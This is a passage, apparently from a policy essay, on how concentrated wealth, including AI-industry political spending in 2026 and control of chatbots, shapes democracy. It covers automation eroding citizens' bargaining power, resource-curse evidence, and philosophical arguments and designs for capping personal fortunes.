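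Experiments avoid both problems. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on a party label. Results from the 2026 primaries fit this pattern only loosely. Cryptocurrency groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it backing winners, but in Illinois they and the AI groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

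Election results may be a poor measure of the influence that political spending buys. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), one aim of the spending on Bores was to send a message to other candidates who were thinking of supporting stricter rules. If a legislator sees $8 million spent against a colleague and drops a bill, the election results won't show it. Small donations to safe incumbents work by rewarding loyalty instead. Voters also have trouble objecting to influence they can't see. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate who won his primary. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

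### Lobbying and access

Donations buy meetings. Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask 191 congressional offices to meet local campaign donors, and randomly varied whether the request revealed that they were donors. When it did, members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend. Random assignment makes this among the cleanest causal evidence in the field. It shows that donors get more access, but a meeting may not change how a member votes.

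Evidence of lobbying's effects is weaker. Brian Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that American firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates the next. This timing suggests that lobbying lowers a firm's taxes, but firms may also lobby more when a tax break already looks likely.

It is also unclear whether money changed AI policy. The Next Web (2026) describes the industry's central demand as a single national framework in place of state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls this a direct boost to industry lobbyists. By then, technology companies had given seven-figure sums to Trump's inauguration and, according to Tech Oversight, most of the money for his White House ballroom. They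 also got research tax breaks they had sought for years. But donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so Trump may have wanted light regulation anyway, and no one can observe what he would have done without the donations.

### Newspapers, feeds and chatbots

The owner of a news outlet can influence politics without giving a politician anything. *Local News and National Politics* (Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain, 2019) studies the Sinclair Broadcast Group's purchase of a set of American television stations in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same cities, the ones Sinclair bought covered less local politics and more national politics, and their coverage moved to the right. Audiences barely changed, so the shift probably reflected the owner's preferences rather than viewers'.

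Social media feeds can have a similar effect. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X, Musk's platform, to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, apparently because users kept following the accounts it had led them to. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect, so the result depends on the platform. The X experiment does not show that Musk intended the shift towards conservative positions.

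Owning a chatbot could give someone more reach than owning a newspaper, because chatbots answer each person individually and over a billion people use AI. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk with a model instructed to argue for a presidential candidate. Those who opposed Kamala Harris moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale after talking to a model that favoured her, a shift several times larger than a television advertisement usually produces. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to persuade made it more persuasive but less accurate.

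In these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation in which the model argued a case. Nobody has shown that an owner has swung an election by secretly biasing an assistant that people use for recipes and tax returns. The worry has some basis, though, because Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, has produced racist and sexist output that Washington Monthly blames on his manipulation. This power depends on control of the company, which a founder with special voting shares can keep while owning a small part of it. A wealth cap would therefore limit this power only if it forced the founder to give up the votes.

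### Holding office and threatening to leave

Rich people can also run for office themselves. In 2026 the biotech billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy put an estimated $36 million of his own money into the race for governor of Ohio and lost, and another billionaire, Rick Jackson, lost in Georgia. Logan Phillips, who runs an election-forecasting site, told Gioino that donations from individuals predict results much better than outside spending or a candidate's own money. Many small donations are a sign of popularity, which candidates cannot buy with their own money. But a fortune does get a candidate a serious hearing that others have to earn, and Trump's election shows that a billionaire can win.

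Wealthy people and companies can influence policy by threatening to invest elsewhere, even if they back no candidate and make no donations. When Amazon announced in 2017 that it would build a second headquarters, 238 places in North America sent proposals, many with large tax breaks. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) reviewed such deals across the United States and found some direct gains in jobs but no strong evidence of wider growth. Officials may still offer them, because losing a big employer is a visible failure. Some billionaires used the same threat against the wealth tax on California's 2026 ballot.

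AI could strengthen this threat if a few firms came to supply most of a government's tax revenue. But communities do sometimes refuse. Stan reports that in November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Data centres are easier to turn down than a business that employs half the town, because they raise electricity prices and employ few people.

### Limiting the influence and leaving the fortune

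Someone who values large fortunes because they fund investment can accept all this evidence and still oppose a wealth cap. If the problem is money's influence on politics, the law could keep money out of politics without limiting how rich people can be. Unlike a cap on billionaires' wealth, such rules would also cover companies and rich donors who aren't billionaires.

In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled out the most direct remedy, which is to limit political spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it let Congress limit donations to candidates, because these can corrupt, but struck down limits on what candidates and independent groups spend. It also held that government may not restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others, which is what people worried about billionaires' influence want it to do. *Citizens United* (2010) extended the protection to companies'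 independent spending. A few months later an appeals court allowed unlimited donations to groups that spend independently, which created the super PAC. Only a reversal by the Court or a constitutional amendment could restore the limits.

| Measure | Can American lawmakers adopt it? | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on donations to candidates | Yes | Super PACs and candidates who pay for themselves |
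| Limits on campaign spending | Only for candidates who accept them in return for public money | Everyone who declines, and all outside groups |
| Public funding | Yes, but without extra money triggered by a rival's spending | Rich donors can still outspend it |
| Disclosure of donors | Yes | Companies and nonprofits that hide who paid |
| Limits on media ownership | Yes for broadcasters, and elsewhere mainly through competition law | One person can still control a platform or an AI model |

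Disclosure may be harder to enforce than it sounds. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. In Texas, voters knew who was paying for the attacks, and disclosure helped them punish the spending but did not stop it.

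Public funding is more promising. Seattle sends every registered voter four $25 vouchers to give to candidates in city elections. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonan (2022) compared Seattle with similar cities and found that the scheme nearly doubled the number of candidates, greatly increased the number of donors and made incumbents less likely to win. If 5% of about 240 million eligible Americans each gave $100 in vouchers, they would put $1.2 billion into a national election, nearly five times what the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in 2026. But private donors can respond by spending more.

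Other democracies have gone further, with moderately encouraging results. Britain has limited spending by parliamentary candidates since the 19th century. Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) studied changes in the formula that raised the limit in only some constituencies, and found that where candidates could spend more, fewer people stood, elections became less competitive and incumbents gained. In Brazil, Eric Avis and colleagues (2022) found that stricter limits on mayoral campaigns brought in more candidates, who were on average less wealthy. French evidence is less favourable to spending limits themselves. Nikolaj Broberg and colleagues (2022) compared local districts just above and below the population at which both a spending limit and public reimbursement begin. Incumbents did worse above that threshold, but this seems to have been due to the reimbursement rather than the limit.

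These studies measure who stands for office and who wins, but not whether policy then follows ordinary people's wishes. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer and colleagues repeated Gilens's analysis for Germany, where private money matters much less in campaigns, and found that policy there also follows the opinions of the better-off and largely ignores those of the poor. Wealth may work through channels that campaign rules do not cover, or the pattern may have other causes, such as parliaments full of university graduates. In either case, campaign limits alone cannot fix it, and a cap on billionaires' wealth would not address those other causes.

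A wealth cap would also leave much campaign money in place. Under a $1 billion cap, Musk would have had to give up almost half of his permitted wealth to spend $450 million on one election cycle. But each $25 million gift to Leading the Future, the largest AI political network of 2026, would have cost a donor at the cap only 2.5% of their wealth, so the network could have raised about the same amount.

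## Establishing what citizens lose when their work is no longer needed

Few citizens have ever been able to match the influence of rich donors, but governments and employers need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Citizens have leverage because they can refuse. Automation could take away this leverage even from people whose incomes it does not reduce. Researchers disagree about whether democracy would survive the loss.

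### Why elites give up power

The best-known account of democracy as a bargain comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that fear of revolution led the rich of the 19th century to give the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the next reform, in 1867, which gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. British taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

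If the rich had kept power and promised people payments to stay quiet, they could have stopped paying once the unrest passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared. If rulers promise everyone $30,000 a year but pay only when a revolt is possible, which is one year in ten, the promise is worth an average of $3,000 a year. Giving people the vote makes the promise credible because those who receive the money then decide whether it continues.

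A constant threat can also make a promise credible, because the rulers can never safely break it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why 19th-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), put the bargain into symbols. An elite concedes democracy when:

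θ > μ, μ < μ\* and κ ≥ κ̃

Here θ is the elite's share of national income, μ is the share of income that a revolution would destroy, and κ is the share that repression would destroy. The first inequality means that citizens would gain from a revolution. The second means that they would still prefer revolution to a promise of transfers. The third means that repression would cost the elite at least as much as democracy. Democracy must also leave citizens at least as well off as a revolution would, or they revolt anyway.

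If taxes do no economic damage, the two thresholds are:

μ\* = θ − pτ(θ − δ) and κ̃ = τ(θ − δ)/θ

In these formulas, δ is the elite's share of the population, τ is the tax rate citizens would choose, and p is the chance that the elite keeps its promise. In a hypothetical country with an income of 100, an elite of one-tenth of the population receives 60. Citizens would choose a 40% tax and share the proceeds equally among everyone. The elite has a 25% chance of keeping a promise to do the same. A revolution would destroy half of all income, and repression would destroy 40%.

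| Outcome | Citizens receive | Elite receives |
|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without concessions | 40 | 60 |
| Elite rule with promised transfers | 45 on average | 55 on average |
| Democracy | 60 | 40 |
| Revolution | 50 | 0 |
| Repression | 24 | 36 |

Citizens would rather revolt than accept a promise worth 45. The elite must then choose between democracy, which gives it 40, and repression, which gives it 36, so it concedes democracy.

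Other historians credit Enlightenment ideals, competition between factions of the elite, or pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably played a part, especially in winning women the vote. Later work by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality after taxes, which complicates the premise that it takes from the rich.

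### When citizens have less to withhold

Automation would change this bargain. In December 2002, opponents of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, including managers of the state oil company, began a strike that crippled the economy for two months. If machines had run the wells, the managers' strike would not have stopped oil production. Rulers also need soldiers who will obey. When Romania's government tried to crush protests in December 1989, the army sided with the demonstrators. Autonomous weapons would carry out any order, provided that their operators could actually control them.

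Both changes reduce the income that repression destroys. If repression destroyed 5% of income instead of 40%, the elite in the example would keep 57 by using force and only 40 under democracy. Revolution could also become more destructive, for instance if owners could disable their machines remotely. If a revolution destroyed 70% of income, citizens would end up with 30, less than the 40 they already have, and the elite could ignore the threat of one.

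Automation would also raise the elite's share of income, giving citizens more reason to revolt and the elite more reason to repress them. If the elite received 95 out of 100, citizens would have so little that almost any revolution would leave them better off. But citizens would also want much higher taxes. An 80% tax would leave the elite with 27, so the elite would prefer repression to the tax even if repression destroyed as much as 72% of income.

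The 19th-century rich were deciding whether to create a democracy, whereas today's rich countries already have one. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elections give citizens legal power even if they later lose the means to strike or riot. Parties and other organisations grow up around elections and will fight to keep them. But an elite can also overthrow a democracy, and in the original example it gains from a coup that costs less than a third of national income. In this theory, durable institutions help protect democracy, but the falling cost of force makes a coup more attractive to the elite.

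### What AI might do to governments

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a government funded by AI revenue to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Most governments pay for schools, roads and honest courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by AI companies gets no such return. Drago and Laine write that many parents may still want a human teacher, but that the state would have no financial reason to fund the school.

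One proposal is to watch where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rising corporate share would be ambiguous, though, because a few very profitable years could produce it while most people were still working.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, since AI does not run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. They also think competition between states would discourage a basic income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund one might fall behind a country that did not. They cite the shift from bronze to iron weapons as historical support. Bronze was scarce, so a small class of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power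 and wealth became less concentrated.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anyone behaves badly. In their scenario, officials hand tasks to AI one by one because it does each of them better. The state then depends less on citizens' taxes and on human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems also draft and interpret statutes, citizens may need another AI system to find out what their rights are. Elections could continue while voters, and even politicians, have less and less effect on what the government does.

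The paper by Kulveit and colleagues raises a problem for anyone designing a floor. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen enough to live on. Citizens no longer fund the state, so they lose one of their holds over it, and the state gains a hold over them because it can cut off the money. In the paper's terms, redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state just as the state is becoming less reliable.

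This seems right about citizens but incomplete about governments. Large companies can already sway policy by threatening to leave, so the danger may be that governments listen to a few big taxpayers rather than to nobody.

Both accounts also assume that AI keeps improving until people are unnecessary almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled after AI had automated only some jobs, electricians and nurses could still strike.

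### What AI might do to firms and markets

The claims about companies need fewer assumptions. Drago and Laine observe that Silicon Valley firms have offered staff high salaries, free meals and laundry because good programmers could go elsewhere. A company that can rent an equally good AI programmer has no reason to offer such pay and benefits. Drago and Laine expect AI developers to collect a share of income from the whole economy, first by selling to every other business and then by competing with those businesses. Cafés and other firms that serve ordinary people would lose their customers.

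Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on consumption. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so what people want largely determines what companies produce. Most people can spend because they earn wages. If those wages disappeared, production would shift towards whatever the remaining buyers wanted, including data centres and power plants for AI. In the milder version, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford. Managers who wanted to keep people in charge would also struggle, because rivals that let AI make decisions would move faster.

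An income floor could restore some of what citizens lose. People with a guaranteed $30,000 a year can still buy coffee. As long as there are jobs, the payment also gives workers more freedom to turn down bad ones.

Profit-seeking is enough to produce most of these effects on firms. Governments would neglect their citizens only if elections also stopped protecting them, and the main evidence that this can happen comes from oil states.

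### The evidence from oil states

Scholars of the Middle East summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old slogan. A government with oil money can avoid taxing its citizens, buy off pressure groups and pay for a large police force. Hundreds of studies have since reported that oil wealth is associated with autocracy.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo avoided the pitfalls of comparing countries with one another by measuring each against its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no systematic tendency for oil and minerals to undermine democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The big oil change*. They conceded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s but found that oil had done pronounced harm to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies had taken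 most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured them. Researchers still dispute how robust the later result is.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. Those profits now go mostly to private shareholders, much as oil profits once went to foreign companies. A government that taxed them heavily to pay for a floor would move closer to the position of the oil states after 1980. Leaving the profits with shareholders also has a drawback, because shareholders can spend them on politics.

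Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), explain why studies of oil and democracy disagree. Some researchers test whether oil makes a country less democratic, while others test whether it helps an existing autocracy last. Early studies measured oil wealth badly, and few studies, early or recent, deal convincingly with the possibility that politics also affects oil income. The pattern also varies by region. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern producers have stayed autocratic, and African and Southeast Asian producers have had mixed outcomes.

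Smith and Waldner conclude that any oil curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect survivorship bias, because the sample may include only the cases that lasted. After correcting for this bias, they find no evidence of a curse, and they think oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere survive.

This seriously weakens any claim that governments with easy revenue inevitably neglect their people. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an oil government still needs officials, soldiers and usually many taxpayers, so no oil state shows what happens when a government can do without nearly everyone.

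### Norway and Oman

Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, suggests a way to explain the exceptions. In his model, citizens' bargaining strength depends on how much the ruler needs their support and whether they can withdraw it without hurting themselves. Institutions that already constrain the ruler when the resource money arrives tend to survive, but a ruler who is unconstrained at that point has little reason to create them afterwards.

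Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable officials, working courts and an inquisitive press long before it found oil. It has put its oil income into a national fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Rich democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before AI revenue arrived. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a windfall, but that is easier than governing a population whose work has no economic value.

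Oman had no such institutions. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare it with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand.

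Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats rulers face. Autocrats who fear revolt build welfare states, and those who feel safe enrich themselves. Omanis gained a good floor in this way, but not the power to choose their government. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect citizens in an autocracy with advanced AI, because surveillance could detect a revolt early and drones could defeat it. An autocrat who no longer feared his subjects could then stop paying them.

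### People whom rich countries already support

Every rich country supports large numbers of people who produce little for the market, especially the old. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) cites these transfers, and those to disabled and destitute people, as a reason to think that pessimism about citizens whose work is no longer needed "may be too fatalistic". Pensioners cannot threaten to stop working, but they can vote, and governments are notoriously afraid of them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people in an automated economy could still elect representatives and regulate AI. Even *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that expects AI to lock in existing power imbalances, accepts that governments could afford a basic income.

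Pensions are good evidence that people can keep an income even when they cannot withhold labour, but weaker evidence about a society where hardly anyone works. Today's workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and because they would otherwise have to support their parents directly. The owner of a robot factory does not expect to end up on basic income. But people on basic income would be a large majority of voters, unlike pensioners. Much therefore depends on whether votes still decide policy when the owners hold nearly all the money, which no country has tried.

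Discontented voters could also endanger the arrangement. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while the rest cared more about purpose, company or status. One-fifth said they would stay in their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to see politics as rigged, and the link was strongest among those who valued work for reasons other than money. The survey cannot show that one belief caused the other, but it suggests that a government could replace everyone's lost wages in full and still face an angry electorate, some of whom might support a leader who promised to abolish the institutions.

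### Telling a stable promise from a fragile one

A promise to support citizens is fragile if the people who fund it can agree to stop. Trammell and Ho note that when a rich person evades tax today, everyone else's taxes pay for the courts that pursue him. They contrast this with a world where robot owners support the population only because each expects the others to punish anyone who stops giving. The payments could end if there were a shock or if the owners privately renegotiated. The same could happen with a tax if only a handful of companies paid it.

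| | State pensions in a rich democracy | Welfare in Oman | Basic income from a tax on a few AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | The legislature | The ruler | The legislature, under pressure from the companies |
| Whether recipients can vote them out | Yes | No | Yes, while elections are fair |
| What ending it would cost them | Votes, including those of workers who expect a pension | A risk of revolt | Votes, but hardly any production |

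The promise in the last column depends almost entirely on elections. It could last for a very long time, but nothing else protects it if someone rigs the vote or persuades the courts to ignore it. Some designs are weaker still because they let an official suspend one person's payments without a court's approval. The government can then punish its critics one at a time without cutting the programme.

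One way to test a proposed floor is to ask what would stop a government that wanted to halve it next year. The floor is fragile if a budget vote is enough and the only people who object are those who depend on the money. It is more secure if the government would also have to amend a constitution, overcome independent courts or take assets that citizens already own. Giving people new forms of economic leverage would add another obstacle.

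Workers who want a durable floor also have reason to secure it while a strike can still stop production. England's Parliament was in a similar position in 1688, when it removed James II with the help of a Dutch army that it could not expect to call on again. It used that moment to secure regular parliaments and control over public finance, which Acemoglu and Robinson treat as a model of how to turn temporary strength into lasting power.

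## Deciding whether to cap fortunes, and where

A wealth cap would make a floor safer by ensuring that nobody with a reason to abolish it has the money to try. No country seems to have capped total personal wealth, so the debate rests mostly on philosophy and arithmetic. Much of the philosophy comes from Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht University.

### Two arguments for a maximum

Plato suggested in the *Laws* that no citizen should own more than four times as much as any other, as Jacobin (2026) recalled when Musk became a trillionaire. Robeyns named the modern view that wealth should be limited "limitarianism" and defended it with two main arguments in *Having Too Much* (2017).

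Robeyns's democratic argument starts from the premise that citizens should have equal political influence. Rich people can buy more influence than others, and they give up very little by doing so. A cleaner who donates $100 may go without something she needs, whereas someone with $1 billion can donate $10 million and live as before. Robeyns thinks campaign rules would help but not enough, because much of this influence passes through clubs, schools and private conversations. The philosopher Dean Machin proposes letting the super-rich choose between a 100% tax on their excess wealth and losing some political rights. Robeyns doubts that this would be enough either, because a billionaire without a vote could still telephone a minister.

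In her argument from unmet needs, Robeyns proposes that citizens decide together what a fully flourishing life requires. In Europe that might include good health care, housing, education and a decent car, but not a private jet. The cost of such a life is the "riches line", which she illustrates with €200,000 a year. In her view, money above the line adds nothing to its owner's flourishing, so it should go to poor or otherwise disadvantaged people, or to shared problems such as climate change.

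Money above a wealth cap can still benefit its owner. Someone with $5 billion who wants to build a space telescope, for example, has a use for the last billion. *Limitarianism, Upper Limits, and Minimal Thresholds* (Timmer 2024) shows that limitarians can accept this and argue instead that other people's needs outweigh the owner's interest. The case for a cap then depends on how well someone else would use the money, so it is weaker if the government would waste it.

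Robeyns (2024) adds that nobody deserves a great fortune, because so much of it comes from luck and the work of earlier generations. She cites Tom Malleson's estimate that this collective inheritance accounts for 99.9% of the income of the top 1%. But the same estimate puts the figure at 97% for a median worker. If this argument defeats the billionaire's claim to her income, it nearly defeats the worker's too, so it supports redistribution in general better than it supports a cap.

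The democratic argument and the needs argument support different tax rates. To pay for urgent needs, a government should choose the rate that raises the most money, which Robeyns puts at about 70% for top incomes. A 100% rate raises less, because nobody has a financial reason to earn the extra money. But if the aim is political equality, a 100% rate can be right even if it raises nothing. Robeyns accepts this conflict and says a society more concerned about needs should choose the lower rate.

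### Where Robeyns would draw the line

Robeyns distinguishes a political limit, which the law and institutions should aim at, from an ethical limit that people should set for themselves. For the Netherlands she suggests a political limit of about €10 million per person. Her ethical limit is about €1 million, according to Utrecht University's *What is limitarianism?*. In an opinion piece for American readers, she suggested a higher limit of perhaps $20 million, "but surely not $1 billion", because Americans have to save more for illness and old age.

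She describes these numbers as rough estimates. To set the political limit, a society would have to ask at what level a fortune threatens democracy or its owner's lifestyle harms the environment, how much people must be able to earn to keep innovating, and where spending becomes wasteful. These questions will produce different limits, and in *Why Limitarianism?* (2023) Robeyns accepts that a limit meant to protect democracy need not match the riches line. In *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*, Icardi (2023) would ignore flourishing and set the limit where wealth lets people dominate public decisions.

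The 2026 midterms offer a rough test of Icardi's approach. A $1 billion cap would hardly have hindered the $25 million gifts to Leading the Future. Under a $100 million cap, such a gift would take at least a quarter of any donor's wealth, and under a $20 million cap nobody could make it alone. If political equality is the reason for a cap, $1 billion looks too high. But a $20 million cap would also affect the owner of a family firm with 150 employees. She has little political influence and might have to sell part of the business. Owners like her far outnumber billionaires and are more likely to have voters' sympathy.

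A government could start by measuring extreme wealth. In *Let's be clear*, Burchardt, Robeyns and Vaughan (2025) propose an "extreme wealth line", which marks the level at which the harms of concentrated wealth become unacceptable. It would be a statistic, like the poverty line, and nobody would lose money for being above it.

### Objections and replies

Critics can call any wealth cap arbitrary, since nobody becomes a threat to democracy by earning one more euro. *Limitarianism* (Timmer, 2023) replies that people who disagree about the number can still agree on a procedure for setting it, such as a vote or a panel of experts, and may prefer an imperfect limit to none. This answers the objection to the exact figure, just as we can justify a speed limit of 50 without proving that 51 is dangerous. It is less help in choosing between $20 million and $1 billion, where people disagree about what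 the cap is for.

In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Huseby (2023) objects that the real problem is inequality. Suppose the limit is 10, Anna has 5 and Ben has 15. A cap takes 5 from Ben, but he still has twice as much as Anna unless some other principle requires giving her the money. And if everyone were equally rich, nobody's surplus would threaten political equality. Huseby concludes that anyone worried about unequal influence should aim for equality directly.

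Huseby is right that a cap isn't a complete theory of justice, but Robeyns doesn't offer it as one. She wants a guide for the world as it is, and Timmer adds that people with different theories of justice could all support a cap. In *Presumptive Limitarianism* Timmer also defends a cap as a default for decision-makers who disagree about what justice requires or lack the facts to apply it. But Huseby's point suggests setting the cap relative to what other people own.

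Many supporters of a generous floor think it makes a cap unnecessary. A floor would largely answer the needs argument, at least within one country. Robeyns herself writes that in a "blissful world" with no unmet needs, no injustice and no way to buy political influence, limitarianism would require no redistribution. If AI made a country rich enough to meet everyone's needs, the case for a cap there would rest almost entirely on the democratic argument, which a floor does not answer.

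The usual economic objection is that a cap destroys incentives. Timmer quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who calls a 100% marginal tax rate "a recipe for economic collapse". The philosophers Volacu and Dumitru also worry that generous rich people would have less to give away. On incentives, Robeyns replies that people also work for challenge, honour and enjoyment. This is plausible for a founder who already has $1 billion, but less so for an engineer deciding whether to leave a safe job for a start-up under a €10 million cap. Nobody has good evidence on the size of the effect on incentives.

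Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, responds to Volacu and Dumitru by proposing an inheritance tax, based on an idea from Eugenio Rignano, whose rate rises each time the same wealth passes to a new heir. Suppose the rate is 20% the first time and 60% the second. A founder leaves $100 million, so her son gets $80 million, and he earns another $50 million himself. When he dies, his children keep $32 million of his mother's money and $40 million of his own. The lower rate on his own earnings gave him a good reason to work, while the old fortune has shrunk by about two-thirds. But the five richest people in the world all made their money as founders. The tax would not touch them while they lived and, in this example, would take only 20% when they died, so it preserves incentives by not limiting founders' power.

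Trammell and Patel argue that if machines did all the work, the state would no longer need to let people keep large rewards for hard work and entrepreneurship. But saving would matter more, because growth would come from accumulating capital. A person at the cap has no reason to save another dollar, so a cap could slow growth unless the state or other citizens saved more.

Defenders of property rights reject any cap on wealth. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a million basketball fans who each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else, and every fan paid willingly. Nozick argues that to preserve a limit on wealth, the state would have to keep interfering with such free choices. Robeyns replies that Nozick's theory assumes people acquired their first holdings fairly, which is rarely true.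 That may be so, but it does little to justify capping the fortune of a founder whose customers paid freely for a useful product.

The democratic argument is a better reply to Nozick, because fans who buy a ticket don't agree to let the player influence their laws. A follower of Nozick could respond that the state should restrict rich people's political influence and leave their money alone. The disagreement then depends on whether such restrictions can work.

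Some critics also equate a cap with communism. In *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, Robeyns (2025) answers that markets and private property could stay, though the pursuit of profit would have to become less dominant. She calls the cap a "regulative ideal", a goal worth pursuing even if no country fully reaches it.

### Forms a cap can take

| Form | Example | Effect of fast growth | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
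| Fixed sum | $1 billion | Gets stricter every year | Eventually catches people who are only moderately rich |
| Multiple of the median | 5,000 times the wealth of a typical household | Loosens only if typical households gain | Falls to zero if the typical household owns nothing |
| Limit on inheritance | $10 million per heir over a lifetime | Gets stricter if the sum is fixed | Leaves founders alone while they live |
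| Limit on voting control | No more than 10% of the votes in any large company | Little direct effect | Leaves money to spend on politics |
| Minimum spending rule | Spend 10% of wealth every year | Gets weaker if returns rise | Owners can spend the money on politics |

A cap set at a fixed dollar amount becomes stricter as the economy grows. At 2% growth, a $1 billion cap takes 35 years to halve relative to national income. At 10%, it takes about seven years. After 30 years at 10%, the economy is about 17 times larger, and the cap is equivalent to a cap of $57 million today. Supporters of a strict cap might welcome this, since the legislature could start with a high limit and growth would make it stricter. But a legislator who picked $1 billion to spare ordinary business owners would have to keep raising it.

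Tying the cap to median wealth avoids this as long as the typical household shares in the growth. If the median is $200,000, a multiple of 5,000 gives a cap of $1 billion, and every extra $1,000 for the typical household raises the cap by $5 million. The richest people would then have a reason to want others to own more. A cap tied to average wealth would work badly, because the average rises even when only the rich gain. Plato's limit of four times the poorest citizen's holding would be stricter than he intended. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so the limit would allow no one any wealth unless the country first guaranteed everyone a minimum amount of capital.

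A limit on voting control targets power within companies. If a founder's special shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, owning 13% of the company gives her 60% of the votes. The law could ban such shares or limit any one person's votes, and the founder would keep the money. This would intrude much less on property than a wealth cap and deal more directly with the danger of one person controlling a widely used AI model.

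Trammell and Patel tentatively suggest a minimum spending rule, modelled on the American requirement that charitable foundations spend 5% of their assets a year. The state would confiscate whatever an owner was required to spend but did not. They call it a somewhat "ham-fisted" 100% tax on saving above a set level, but see some value in its simplicity and in not having to call it a tax. A lifetime version would cap inheritances instead.

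A required spending rate shrinks a fortune only if it exceeds the return on investment. A $10 billion fortune that earns 7% a year grows by 2% if its owner must spend 5%, and shrinks by 3% if the owner must spend 10%. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so the foundations' 5% rate would do almost nothing to limit fortunes. They also note that owners might "spend" on things that resemble investment, such as research.

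Political spending is a more serious loophole. Even at the 5% rate, the owner of a $10 billion fortune would have to spend $500 million a year, more than Musk gave over the whole 2026 election cycle. Unless the law excluded political spending, a rule meant to limit fortunes could push more money into elections.

### A founder with $300 billion

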